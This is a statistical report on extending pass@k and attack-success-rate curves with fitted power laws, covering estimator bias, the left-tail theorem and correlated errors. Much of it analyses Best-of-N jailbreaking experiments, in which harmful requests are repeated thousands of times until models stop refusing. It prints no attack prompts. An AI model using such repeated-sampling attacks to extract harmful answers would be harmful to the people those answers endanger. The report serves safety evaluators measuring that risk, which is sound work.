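# Extending pass@k and attack-success curves with a fitted power law: bias, variance and how the forecasts compare

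## What a pass@k curve is and when it follows a power law

Pass@k is the chance that a language model solves a problem at least once in k tries, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. Researchers report it mainly for tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, such as coding problems with test cases or mathematics problems with a known answer. A pass@k curve shows how pass@k grows with k, and the growth can be large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, 10,000 tries at each problem in the CodeContests programming benchmark. Its pass@1 was 0.02% and its pass@10,000 was 7.1%.

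Safety evaluators draw the same curve for harmful requests. They repeat each request many times with random variation and count an answer as a "success" if the model should have refused to give it.

Evaluators often want to know pass@k for a much larger k than they have measured. One reason they don't measure it directly is cost. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of repair tasks from real code repositories, Brown and colleagues paid $10.80 for five attempts per task with a cheap model and $51 for one attempt per task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those 2024 prices, 10,000 attempts per task would have cost about $21,600 with the cheap model and $510,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

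The other reason is that the public makes far more attempts than any evaluator. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that some systems handle billions of interactions a day. A harmful answer that never appears in 100 test attempts can still appear in use, and an attacker can keep asking. They aimed to predict pass@k for k up to about 1,000 from between one and 100 attempts per problem.

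### Notation

An attempt is one independent run of the model on one problem, with a verdict of success or failure. The benchmark has m problems, and the evaluator makes n attempts on each. Problem i has a success probability p_i, the chance that a single attempt on it succeeds. All k attempts on that problem fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1/m) · Σ (1 − p_i)^k,

where the sum runs over the m problems. The attack success rate, ASR@k, is the same quantity for harmful requests. The failure curve F(k) = 1 − pass@k is the average chance that all k attempts fail.

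Much of the literature plots the negative log pass rate, −log(pass@k), instead of F(k). The two are nearly equal when F(k) is small but differ widely when it is large. The negative log pass rate is 0.051 when F(k) = 0.05 and 2.3 when F(k) = 0.9.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, stress that p_i depends on the whole test set-up, so a new prompt, length limit or answer checker gives a new p_i. The formula also assumes that each attempt is an independent draw with the same p_i, so it doesn't apply to methods in which the model sees its earlier failures and corrects them.

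Real data can depart from the ideal in smaller ways. One widely used set of attack-success data comes from an experiment that sampled attempts in batches of 60 and stopped work on a request at the first success or after 10,000 attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyse these data as "independent attempts" but acknowledge in an appendix that the phrase is "not fully correct".

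### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

Nobody observes p_i. The evaluator sees s successes in n attempts, and for k up to n there is a standard estimate of that problem's pass@k, which the literature credits to a 2021 paper on code generation by Mark Chen and colleagues:

1 − C(n−s, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of k-sized subsets of the attempts that contain only failures. With n = 10, s = 2 and k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three attempts, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain neither success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.533. Any k of the n attempts have the same probability of all failing as k new ones, so the fraction equals (1 − p_i)^k on average. Averaging the estimate over the m problems gives the benchmark's pass@k.

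Schaeffer and colleagues repeat the 2021 paper's warning that putting the observed success rate s/n straight into the formula gives a biased estimate of pass@k. Here that estimate is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. An example with a larger k makes the bias easier to see and illustrates what bias and variance mean.

Suppose p_i = 0.1 and n = 10, and the evaluator wants pass@10, whose true value is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651. If the ten attempts were repeated many times, the shortcut would average 0.494, which is too low by about 0.16. This error is its bias. The standard estimate would average the true value, so it has no bias, but it has more variance, meaning scatter around its own average. Each result is either 0 (no success in ten) or 1 (at least one), which gives a standard deviation of 0.48, against 0.38 for the shortcut. Averaging over a benchmark of 100 such problems divides both standard deviations by ten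 but leaves the shortcut's bias unchanged.

A forecast also has a bias and a variance. If an evaluator repeated the entire experiment many times, with n fresh attempts per problem, and forecast pass@1,000 each time, the bias would be the difference between the average forecast and the true value, and the variance would measure how much the forecasts differ from one another. Testing more problems of the same kind reduces the variance, but not the bias that comes from assuming the wrong shape of curve. Kazdan and colleagues score forecasts by mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance, so a poor score can come from either.

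The standard estimate is defined only up to k = n because it relies on choosing k attempts from the n that were made. For k above n, no estimate computed from s can be unbiased for every p_i. The average of any such estimate over repeated experiments is a polynomial in p_i of degree at most n, while (1 − p_i)^k has degree k. Extending the curve beyond n therefore requires an assumption about its shape, usually that it follows a power law.

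### How exponentials average to a power law

A power law is a curve of the form a·k^(−b). On log-log axes it is a straight line, and b is its steepness. Ten times as many attempts cut failure to a tenth if b = 1, but only halve it if b = 0.3.

On any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p_i)^k, which falls exponentially rather than as a power law and so bends ever more steeply downward on log-log axes. For p_i = 0.1 it is 0.35 after 10 attempts and 0.00003 after 100. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted this for Pythia, a family of open research models, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, and for several commercial models on 159 harmful requests. They found exponential decline for every problem and request. These plots are limited evidence, because the standard estimate of the failure rate uses only the success count s and, for k well below n, is close to (1 − s/n)^k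 whatever the attempts were like.

The average over problems behaves differently, as an invented benchmark of 127 problems illustrates. The problems fall into seven groups, each ten times harder than the one before and half as large. The table gives the expected number still unsolved after k attempts.

| p_i | Problems | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64 | 22.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
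| 0.01 | 32 | 28.9 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 15.8 | 14.5 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| 0.0001 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.00001 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.000001 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.0000001 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All | 127 | 82.1 | 41.1 | 20.1 | 9.5 |
| F(k) | | 0.646 | 0.324 | 0.158 | 0.075 |

Each row falls rapidly toward zero once k passes 1/p_i, leaving the next, harder group to account for most of the average. Because that group is half the size, F(k) roughly halves with each tenfold increase in k. This is a power law with b close to 0.3, although no single problem in the benchmark follows one.

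The power-law pattern lasts only while there are harder problems left to solve, and the invented benchmark has a finite number of them. Somewhere past ten million attempts, only the hardest problem still matters, and F(k) falls exponentially like that problem's own curve. The same happens on any finite benchmark if every p_i is above zero. In the attack-success data, it happened early for one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Attacks on it succeeded for every request within the permitted number of attempts, and its curve fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the lack of very hard requests for that model.

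F(k) can also fall more slowly than a power law. If some problems have p_i exactly zero, F(k) levels off at their share of the benchmark. Singh and Singh count 87 of 140 CodeContests problems that Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed to solve in 10,000 attempts. We cannot tell from these counts whether those problems are impossible for the model or only very hard.

### The left-tail theorem

The difficulty distribution is the distribution of the p_i over problems, and its left tail is the part near p = 0, where the hardest problems lie. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the left tail alone decides whether F(k) ends up as a power law. Suppose the difficulty distribution has a density f(p), and that for small p it behaves like

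f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1), with C and b positive,

up to an error that shrinks as a higher power of p. Then for large k

F(k) ~ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1, and Γ is the gamma function, Γ(b) = ∫ u^(b−1)·e^(−u) du over u from 0 to infinity. The negative log pass rate has the same limit.

F(k) is the integral of (1 − p)^k·f(p) over all p. For large k, the factor (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is negligible unless p is of the order of 1/k or smaller. So only the left tail contributes, and there we can replace f(p) with C·p^(b−1). Substituting u = kp then gives F(k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b).

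They also show the converse. If the negative log pass rate behaves like A·k^(−b) for large k, then f(p) must behave like (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1) near zero. This converse requires that no positive fraction of problems has p exactly 0, and that the density is continuous near zero and doesn't oscillate wildly there.

Singh and Singh describe the tail by assuming that the share of problems with success probability below x behaves like C·x^b. Their C equals the C above divided by b, so in their notation the limit is C·Γ(b+1)·k^(−b). The result is the same, but the constants from the two papers are not interchangeable.

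The fitted exponents are well below 1. For Pythia on MATH, they range from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest, and for the attack-success curves from 0.256 to 0.492. If these were the limiting exponents, the density of problems would grow without bound as p approaches 0, where problems are hardest.

A benchmark need not look like this. If all problems have the same p, or if every p is at or above some positive minimum, F(k) falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that power laws are so common because benchmark designers deliberately spread the difficulty of their problems, and because researchers may pay more attention to data sets that show a neat pattern.

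The most useful special case is the Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β), where B(α, β) = Γ(α)·Γ(β)/Γ(α+β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The failure curve then has an exact formula for every k:

F(k) = B(α, β+k) / B(α, β).

For large k this approaches (Γ(α+β)/Γ(β))·k^(−α), so the limiting exponent is α. β shapes the easy end of the distribution and affects only the constant in front. With α = β = 1 the Beta distribution is uniform and the formula reduces to F(k) = 1/(k+1).

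In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) uses a Beta distribution for the failure probability 1 − p_i, so α and β are swapped relative to this report and the limiting exponent is β. His typical fitted β of about 0.35 corresponds to an α of the same value here. He also multiplies pass@k by a ceiling factor to allow for curves that level off below 100%.

The theorem holds only for large k, and it doesn't specify how large. In the uniform case, the limiting formula 1/k is twice the true value at k = 1 and 1% too high at k = 100. Other distributions need a far larger k before their limiting formulas become accurate, and the curve at small k can be much steeper or shallower than the limiting power law.

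Even 10,000 attempts may be too few for a fitted exponent to match the theorem's. For the smallest Pythia model on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted 8.026·k^(−0.194) to the negative log pass rate. At k = 10,000 this gives 1.34, or a pass@k of 26% and an F(k) of 0.74. In the theorem's argument, F(k) and the negative log pass rate are interchangeable, but here they differ widely, and on log-log axes the negative log pass rate falls about twice as steeply as F(k). The fitted 0.194 describes the range that the data cover and need not be the exponent that the theorem ties to the left tail.

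## How the line is fitted and extended

To estimate pass@k when k is larger than n, the number of attempts made on each problem, evaluators usually fit a straight line to the known part of the curve and extend it to k. This involves several choices, each of which can change the forecast.

### From attempts to a forecast

The evaluator first counts the successes on each problem and computes the standard estimate of pass@k for values of k up to n. These estimates all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent.

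The evaluator next replaces pass@k with a quantity that can keep falling toward zero, either the negative log pass rate or F(k), because pass@k can't exceed 1 and so can't follow a rising straight line for long. Plotting the logarithm of the chosen quantity against log(k) turns a power law a·k^(−b) into a straight line with slope −b. With the negative log pass rate, the evaluator has to leave out any point where the estimated pass@k is exactly 0 or 1, because it has no finite position on these axes.

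The evaluator then chooses which values of k to include. If every k from 1 to 1,000 is included, 900 of the 1,000 points lie above k = 100, in the last third of the logarithmic axis, so the line mostly follows the end of the curve. Logarithmically spaced values give each tenfold range the same weight. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) uses this spacing for that reason and also drops the first five points. The starting point of the fit matters too, because the early part of a curve often has a different slope from the rest.

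Least squares then gives the a and b that minimize the sum of squared vertical distances from the points to the line. On log-log axes, these distances represent proportional errors in the negative log pass rate. A 10% error counts the same everywhere, although it equals 3.7 percentage points when pass@k is 37% and only 0.1 points when pass@k is 99%. An evaluator can instead fit the curve to pass@k directly, in which case the middle of the curve counts most and points close to 100% hardly count.

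To extend the line, the evaluator puts the larger k into a·k^(−b) and converts the result back into a pass rate. For example, pass@k on the invented benchmark of 127 problems is 35.4% at k = 10, 67.6% at k = 100 and 84.2% at k = 1,000, so the negative log pass rates are 1.039, 0.391 and 0.172. The least-squares line through these three points is 2.49·k^(−0.39). At k = 10,000 it gives 0.068, so the forecast pass rate is e^(−0.068), or 93.4%. The true value is 92.5%.

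An error in the exponent has a larger effect the further the forecast is from the middle of the fitting window. Here that distance is a factor of 100, so an exponent that is too low by 0.05 makes the predicted negative log pass rate 1.26 times too large, which would lower the forecast pass rate from 93.4% to 91.8%. If the forecast had been 50%, the same error would have lowered it to 42%.

### Three formulas that are easy to confuse

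Papers use the phrase "fitting a power law" for several different curves. The table shows each one fitted to the same three points from the invented benchmark.

| Formula | Fitted curve | Forecast of pass@10,000 (true value 92.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| −log(pass@k) = a·k^(−b) | 2.49·k^(−0.39) | 93.4% |
| F(k) = a·k^(−b) | 1.31·k^(−0.31) | 92.1% |
| pass@k = c·k^d | 0.246·k^0.19 | 140% |

If a is positive, the first formula, pass@k = exp(−a·k^(−b)), gives a pass rate between 0 and 1 for every k.

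The second also stays below 1 at large k, where it is the form that Levi derives for the average failure rate. At small k it can give impossible values. In the example it gives F(1) = 1.31, which would be a pass@1 of minus 31%. The first two rows have different exponents, 0.39 and 0.31, for the same data, so exponents from the two formulas can't be compared with each other.

These two formulas give similar forecasts here, but their forecasts can differ widely when success is rare. Suppose pass@10 is 2% and pass@100 is 10%. Extending a line through those two points gives a pass@10,000 of 45% with the first formula and 24% with the second. We can't tell from the two points alone which forecast is closer to the truth.

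The third formula makes pass@k itself a power of k, with no upper limit, and in the example it exceeds 100% at about 1,700 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues print this formula when they describe the usual regression method. Their equation sets −log(pass@k) equal to a linear function of log(k), with one logarithm on the left-hand side where the first formula has two. They attribute the method to Brown and colleagues and to Hughes and colleagues, but both papers used the first formula.

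This looks like more than a misprint, because Kazdan and colleagues report that the regression often predicted pass rates above 1, which neither of the other two formulas can do. They lowered these predictions to 1 before computing errors. Their poor results for regression are therefore evidence against the third formula, but much weaker evidence against the first.

### The original fit was a description

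The first formula entered this literature through Brown and colleagues. They took it from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which had found a power law between a model's average log pass rate on coding problems and the computing power used to train it. Brown and colleagues replaced training compute with the number of attempts and wrote

log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^b.

This is the same curve as the first formula, with the minus signs moved into the constants. The logarithm of a pass rate is negative and rises toward zero, so a and b are both negative. Anyone who copies constants from one paper to another has to check which sign convention each paper uses.

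They chose 40 logarithmically spaced values of k up to 10,000, removed duplicates, and fitted a and b with SciPy's curve-fitting routine. They fitted pass@k directly as exp(a·k^b), so by default the routine minimised squared errors in pass@k rather than distances on log-log axes. To judge the fit, they measured its gap from the curve at 100 points spread over the same range.

Brown and colleagues fitted these curves over the full range of 10,000 attempts per problem and made no prediction beyond it. A close fit of this kind shows that two constants can summarise a measured curve, but not that the first tenth of the curve would have predicted the rest. The formula also did not follow every curve closely. They give the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of mathematics problems written for a proof-checking program. They call their laws less exact than the ones that relate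 a model's performance to its training.

### A forecasting test on harmful requests

Hughes and colleagues repeated each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times as text and up to 7,200 times as images or audio, on a range of commercial and open models. They then tested whether they could have predicted the final attack success rate from the first 1,000 attempts.

Their raw data were one sequence of failures and successes per request. To see how the curve might have looked if the attempts had come in a different order, they shuffled each sequence 100 times by resampling it without replacement. They fitted −log(ASR@k) = a·k^(−b) to each of the 100 resampled curves up to 1,000 attempts, extended each line, and averaged the 100 forecasts.

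| Input | Fitted up to | Forecast at | Mean error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4.4 |
| Images | 1,000 | 7,200 | 6.3 |
| Audio | 1,000 | 7,200 | 2.5 |
| All | | | 4.6 |

For comparison, the paper's cost figures include success rates at 1,000 and 10,000 text attempts for six commercial models. Between those two points, the rate rose by about 15 percentage points on average. It rose from 63% to 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 30% to 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A forecast of no rise after 1,000 attempts would have been too low by that average, so the fitted line was clearly more accurate.

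The forecasts, however, were consistently too low for models with high final rates, though they were accurate for some models with low ones. For GPT-4o with text, the forecast was 5.0 points below the final rate of 88.7%. The line predicted that attacks would fail on about 16% of requests, but they failed on only 11%, so it overstated the number of failures by more than 40%. Errors in this direction are worse for a safety evaluation because they make the model look safer than it is.

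The error bars show the standard deviation of the forecast over the 100 resampled curves, which all come from the same attempts on the same requests. They therefore leave out the variation that new attempts or different requests would add, as well as any bias that all 100 curves share.

The test also extends the line by at most a factor of ten. Hughes and colleagues say future work must confirm the pattern at much larger numbers of attempts.

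### What stopping at the first success does to the curve

The underestimates probably arise partly because attempts on each request stopped at the first success. Each successful sequence therefore has T − 1 failures followed by one success at attempt T. Shuffling moves that success to a random position between 1 and T. It lands first with probability 1/T, so the resampling in effect estimates the request's success probability as 1/T.

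This estimate is too high on average. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success comes at attempt t with probability p·(1 − p)^(t−1), and the mean of 1/T is

Σ p·(1 − p)^(t−1) / t = −p·ln(p) / (1 − p),

with t running from 1 upward. For p = 0.01 this is 0.047, more than four times too high. The reason is that lucky runs count for so much. One run in a hundred succeeds at the first attempt and yields an estimate of 1, and those runs alone bring the average up to 0.01 before any of the others have added to it.

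The inflation shrinks as k grows. For the same request with p = 0.01, the average success rates before and after shuffling are as follows.

| k | True chance of success within k attempts | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.275 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.852 |

Shuffling raises the early part of the curve more than the late part, so the fitted line becomes too flat. On the invented benchmark, with every run cut off at 1,000 attempts, shuffling raises the average pass@10 from 35% to 51% and leaves pass@1,000 unchanged. The exponent fitted through k = 10, 100 and 1,000 drops from 0.39 to 0.30, and the forecast for 10,000 attempts from 93.4% to 92.2%.

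The effect is in the right direction, but it lowers the forecast by only about one percentage point in this example. (The lower forecast is closer to the true 92.5%, because the unshuffled line was slightly too steep.) The effect probably explains only part of the errors that Hughes and colleagues found. The shape of the real curves may also contribute. Hughes and colleagues note that the curve for GPT-4o bends slightly downward on log-log axes, and a straight line fitted to the early part of such a curve will underestimate later success whatever the sampling method.

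The size of the effect also depends on which attempts the records include. Schaeffer and colleagues mention that the attempts ran in batches of 60. If the records include every attempt in the last batch, not just those up to the first success, the average estimate for p = 0.01 would be 0.0145 instead of 0.047.

In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues observe that curves resampled from short runs lie below curves resampled from long ones. They offer a different explanation, which is that their resampling treats a request the model never answered as if its success probability were zero. But shuffling would produce this gap by itself. Suppose the model first answers a request at attempt 2,000. Shuffling the long run puts that success among the first 1,000 attempts half of the time, although the real run had no success there. At 1,000 attempts, the short run therefore gives the right rate on average,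 while the long run gives a rate that is too high. The 1,000-attempt rates in the cost figures above are probably inflated in the same way, in which case the true rise to 10,000 attempts was larger than 15 points.

The appendix also tests a remedy that gives each unanswered request a small random success probability, between the lowest observed value and about 30 times lower. The range came from tuning on a separate run of GPT-4o-mini. The remedy reduced the text error from 5.0 to 3.3 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But with images, it overestimated the final rate by 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The forecast now depended heavily on a guess about requests that had produced no successes. The remedy also keeps 1/T as the success probability of every answered request, so the early part of the curve stays inflated.

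Stopping early caused a separate problem with grading. A run ended when an automatic grader flagged an answer as harmful, and people reviewed the flagged answers later. If they overruled the grader, the request counted as a failure again, but its run did not resume. Hughes and colleagues say this is why the attack success rate levelled off at large k for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. The plateau could otherwise be mistaken for a real limit on the rate.

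An evaluator can avoid the 1/T effect by making the same number of attempts on every request, even after one succeeds. The standard estimate of ASR@k then applies unchanged. If the runs stopped at the first success, the share of requests with T ≤ k is an unbiased estimate of ASR@k for every k up to the cut-off, though it gives a more jagged curve than shuffling does.

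## Why the points on the curve are not independent

Ordinary least squares assumes that the errors in the points are independent. On a pass@k curve they are not, because the evaluator computes every point from the same n attempts. Kazdan and colleagues list this first among their objections to regression, and add that the points also have unequal variances. These two problems cause little bias in the fitted exponent, but they make the fitted line look much more certain than it is.

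### One count fixes a problem's whole curve

For a single problem, the standard estimate of the failure rate, C(n−s, k) / C(n, k), depends on the attempts only through the number of successes s, so s determines the entire curve up to k = n. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, s is 0, 1 or 2 in 92% of experiments, and each of these values gives a different curve.

| s | Chance of this s | Estimated F(10) | Estimated F(50) | Estimated F(100) |
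|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.809 | 0.247 | 0 |
| True value | | 0.904 | 0.605 | 0.366 |

None of these curves has any scatter. For s = 1, the estimate is exactly 1 − k/100. An evaluator could not tell from a curve's shape how far it lies from the true curve.

Kazdan and colleagues state the dependence as a lemma. If 0 < s < n and k is larger than l, then

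estimated pass@k = estimated pass@l + s · Σ C(n−s, j) / ((n−j)·C(n, j)),

with j running from l to k − 1. For n = 10 and s = 2, going from l = 1 to k = 3 gives 0.2 + 2·(0.0889 + 0.0778) = 0.533, the same value as the direct formula. They call this an invertible function of the estimate at l, and conclude that any one point on the curve determines all the others.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. The right-hand side of the formula contains the success count s, which determines the whole curve but can't always be recovered from a single point. An estimate of pass@k below 1 determines s, but an estimate of exactly 1 shows only that s is greater than n − k. For example, the estimate of pass@n is 1 for every s from 1 to n.

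On a benchmark, the curve depends on the histogram of counts. If h_s problems have exactly s successes, the estimated failure curve is

(1/m) · Σ h_s · C(n−s, k) / C(n, k),

where the sum runs over s from 0 to n. One point no longer determines the rest. Two problems with 0 and 10 successes in ten attempts have the same estimated pass@1 as two problems with 5 each, but their estimates of pass@10 are 50% and 100%. The full curve up to k = n contains the same information as the histogram, because one can work back from the curve to every h_s. The formula also forces the estimated failure rate to fall in steps that never grow as k increases, so the curve comes out smooth whatever the attempts were like.

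### How strongly two points move together

The strength of the dependence follows from counting shared attempts. Write q for 1 − p. The estimated failure rate at k is the share of k-sized subsets that contain only failures. Take one subset of k attempts and another of l attempts, with j attempts in common. Together they contain k + l − j different attempts, so the chance that both consist entirely of failures is q^(k+l−j). If they were independent, it would be q^(k+l). Averaging the difference over all pairs of subsets gives the covariance of the two estimates:

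Cov = q^(k+l) · Σ P(j) · (q^(−j) − 1), with P(j) = C(k, j)·C(n−k, l−j) / C(n, l).

P(j) is the hypergeometric probability that two randomly chosen subsets share j attempts. Only pairs that share at least one attempt contribute to the sum, and each contribution is positive. The covariance is the same for pass@k, because subtracting both failure rates from 1 flips the sign of both errors.

Setting l = k in the formula gives the variance of a single point. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the same variance for the chance that all k attempts succeed, and note that replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k. They connect it to the theory of U-statistics, which are averages over subsets of a sample. In another lemma, Kazdan and colleagues prove the two extreme cases, where the variance is p(1 − p)/n at k = 1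 and q^n − q^(2n) at k = n.

For p = 0.01 and n = 100, the formula gives these values.

| k | Standard deviation | Correlation with k = 1 | with k = 10 | with k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | | | |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.998 | | |
| 50 | 0.324 | 0.94 | 0.96 | |
| 100 | 0.482 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The variance at k = 100 is about 2,300 times the variance at k = 1. Both estimates come from the same count, but their correlation is only 0.76 because correlation measures linear dependence and the estimate at k = 100 can only be 0 or 1.

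A common approximation, the delta method, gives the variance of the pass@k estimate as k²·p·(1 − p)^(2k−1)/n. *MaP* (2025) calls the approximation highly accurate when n is large enough. Here it is within half a percent at k = 10, but at k = 100 it gives 0.135 instead of 0.232. *MaP* also concludes that pass@k has a drastically lower variance than the outcome of a single attempt, which has variance p(1 − p), or 0.0099 here. Compared with that single-attempt variance, the variance of the pass@k estimate is only slightly lower at k = 10 and is 23 times higher at k = 100.

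For a fixed set of problems, the benchmark's covariance is the sum of the problems' covariances, divided by m². Mixing problems of different difficulty weakens the dependence between distant points. On the invented benchmark of 127 problems, again with n = 100, the correlation is 0.89 between k = 10 and k = 20 and 0.93 between k = 50 and k = 100, but only 0.39 between k = 10 and k = 100. The noise at k = 10 comes mostly from problems with p = 0.1, and by k = 100 the model has solved nearly all of those. The variances also differ less than they do for the single problem, with the variance at k = 100 about 146 times the variance at k = 1.

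### What this does to an ordinary fit

Correlated errors do not by themselves bias ordinary least squares. The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the heights of the points, and the weights depend only on the values of k. The average slope over repeated experiments therefore depends only on the average heights, regardless of how the errors are correlated. So dependence can't explain why the regression forecasts that Kazdan and colleagues tested erred in a consistent direction. The formula they fitted and the early bend in the curve are more likely reasons.

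Dependence and unequal variance make the method inefficient, so a different weighting of the same points would give a less scattered slope. The larger problem is that the standard error printed by regression software is too small. The software estimates the noise from the distances between the points and the line, and treats each point as independent evidence. But an error that lifts neighbouring points together moves or tilts the line and leaves those distances small.

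Suppose the evaluator makes 100 attempts per problem on the invented benchmark and fits a line to F(k) at k = 10, 20, 50 and 100. The fitted exponent is about 0.30. The covariance formula gives it a standard deviation of 0.029 over repeated experiments on the same problems, while the software would typically report about 0.013. About two-thirds of the squared scatter that the software measures comes from a slight bend in the true curve rather than from sampling noise.

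Adding more values of k makes this worse. Using 40 values over the same range instead of four would cut the reported standard error to roughly a third without any new attempts, but the true scatter would hardly change.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with curves of cumulative cases, where, as in pass@k curves, each case stays in every later point once counted. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of measurement noise. They fitted the same model to the weekly new cases and to the running total to estimate the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Both sets of estimates were about right on average, but with the running totals, the 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25%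 of the time. These fits also greatly underestimated the measurement noise, because accumulation had smoothed it away, so the model seemed to match the data very well.

Published estimates from the 2014 Ebola outbreak show a similar pattern. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compares 16 single-country estimates of the reproduction number and finds that the median interval was about 85% narrower in models fitted to cumulative counts. The estimates come from only eight publications, which also differed in other ways, so the simulation is better evidence that accumulation causes the false precision.

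King and colleagues advise modellers to fit raw data, never accumulated data. The raw data here are the success counts, which are independent from one problem to the next, and distribution-based forecasts fit them directly. Taking differences between neighbouring points on the standard pass@k curve would not be a substitute, because every difference for a problem still depends on the same s.

### High R² and the logarithm

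R², the share of the variation in the heights that the line accounts for, is also weak evidence of a power law. The standard estimate makes every curve smooth, and many smoothly falling curves look straight on log-log axes over a single factor of ten. For example, a benchmark of seven problems, four with p = 0.1, two with p = 0.01 and one with p = 0.001, has a failure rate that must eventually fall exponentially. Yet a line fitted to the exact values of F(k) at k = 10, 20, 50 and 100 on log-log axes has an R² of 0.9995. The line gives a failure rate of 9.2% at k = 1,000, where the true rate is 5.3%, and 3.6% at k = 10,000, where the true rate is below 0.001%.

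Taking logarithms also adds bias. The logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average, by about the variance of that average divided by twice the square of its true value. For 100 problems with p = 0.01 and n = 100, the estimated log F(k) is too low by about 0.009 at k = 100 and by almost nothing at k = 1, so the fitted line is slightly too steep. This bias is small compared with the random error at k = 100, which is about 13% of F(k). With ten such problems, the bias would be roughly ten times larger.

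When the evaluator uses the negative log pass rate, they take a second logarithm, and the direction of the bias depends on the pass rate. The plotted points are too high on average where pass@k is below 1/e (about 37%) and too low where it is above, so a curve that crosses this level tends to be too steep.

Rare successes cause a more serious problem, because if no attempt succeeds, the estimated pass rate is 0 at every k and there is no line to fit. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts on each of 100 requests, and every attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. About 90% of such experiments produce no successes. In the rest, the estimated pass@1 is at least 0.001, ten times the true value. If evaluators report only the experiments they could fit, the reported curves will start far too high.

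### Weighting the points

One way to correct for unequal variances is to weight each point by the inverse of its variance. The weights should come from the variance of the plotted quantity, which can differ a lot from that of pass@k itself. On a benchmark of many problems, each with p = 0.01 and n = 100, the variance at k = 100 is about 2,300 times the variance at k = 1 for pass@k, 17,000 times for log F(k), and 60 times for the logarithm of the negative log pass rate. Weights calculated on one scale can therefore be badly wrong for a fit on another.

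Even with correct weights, the fit treats the points as independent, so the printed standard error is still too small. Weighting also makes the line follow the points at small k more closely, because the estimates there are the most precise. On the invented benchmark, the point at k = 10 would get about 30 times the weight of the point at k = 100. The early part of a curve often has the wrong slope for a long forecast, so weighting can reduce a forecast's variance while increasing its bias.

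Some evaluators leave out the noisiest points instead. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making at least two to four times as many attempts (n) as the largest k reported. It uses n = 32 for k up to 16 with one model and n = 128 for k up to 32 with another. This removes the worst noise, but the ratio of n to k can't guarantee a given precision, which also depends on the number of problems. At k = n/2 in the single-problem example, the standard deviation is 0.32. For the average over 30 such problems, it is 0.059, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±12 percentage points.

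Generalized least squares also accounts for the correlations. It uses the full covariance matrix to combine the points into new quantities with independent errors of equal size, then fits the line to those. If the matrix is known and the true curve is straight, no other unbiased weighted sum of the points estimates the slope with lower variance.

In practice the covariance matrix is nearly singular, so some combinations of points have almost no variance. For p = 0.01 and n = 100, the correlation between k = 99 and k = 100 is above 0.9999. Because the difference between two such points has so little variance, the method gives it a very large weight. A tiny bend in the true curve, or a small error in the matrix, can then change the fitted exponent greatly.

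The evaluator also has to estimate the matrix from the same attempts. Replacing p with s/n gives zero variance for every problem with no successes, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't show that the true probability is zero. A long forecast depends most on these problems. The evaluator can instead estimate the matrix from the spread of the individual problems' curves. But problems with the same s have the same curve, so if the counts take only d different values, the estimated matrix has rank at most d − 1 and has no inverse when the curve has more than d − 1 points. Using four or five well-separated values of k makes the matrix easier to handle, but doesn't help if the true curve bends.

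### Resampling problems or attempts

Resampling avoids the need for a covariance matrix. The evaluator draws m problems at random from the benchmark, with replacement, and keeps each problem's attempts together. They recompute the curve, refit the line and make a new forecast, then repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the forecasts estimates their standard error. Each repetition computes the entire curve from one set of counts, so it preserves the dependence between the points.

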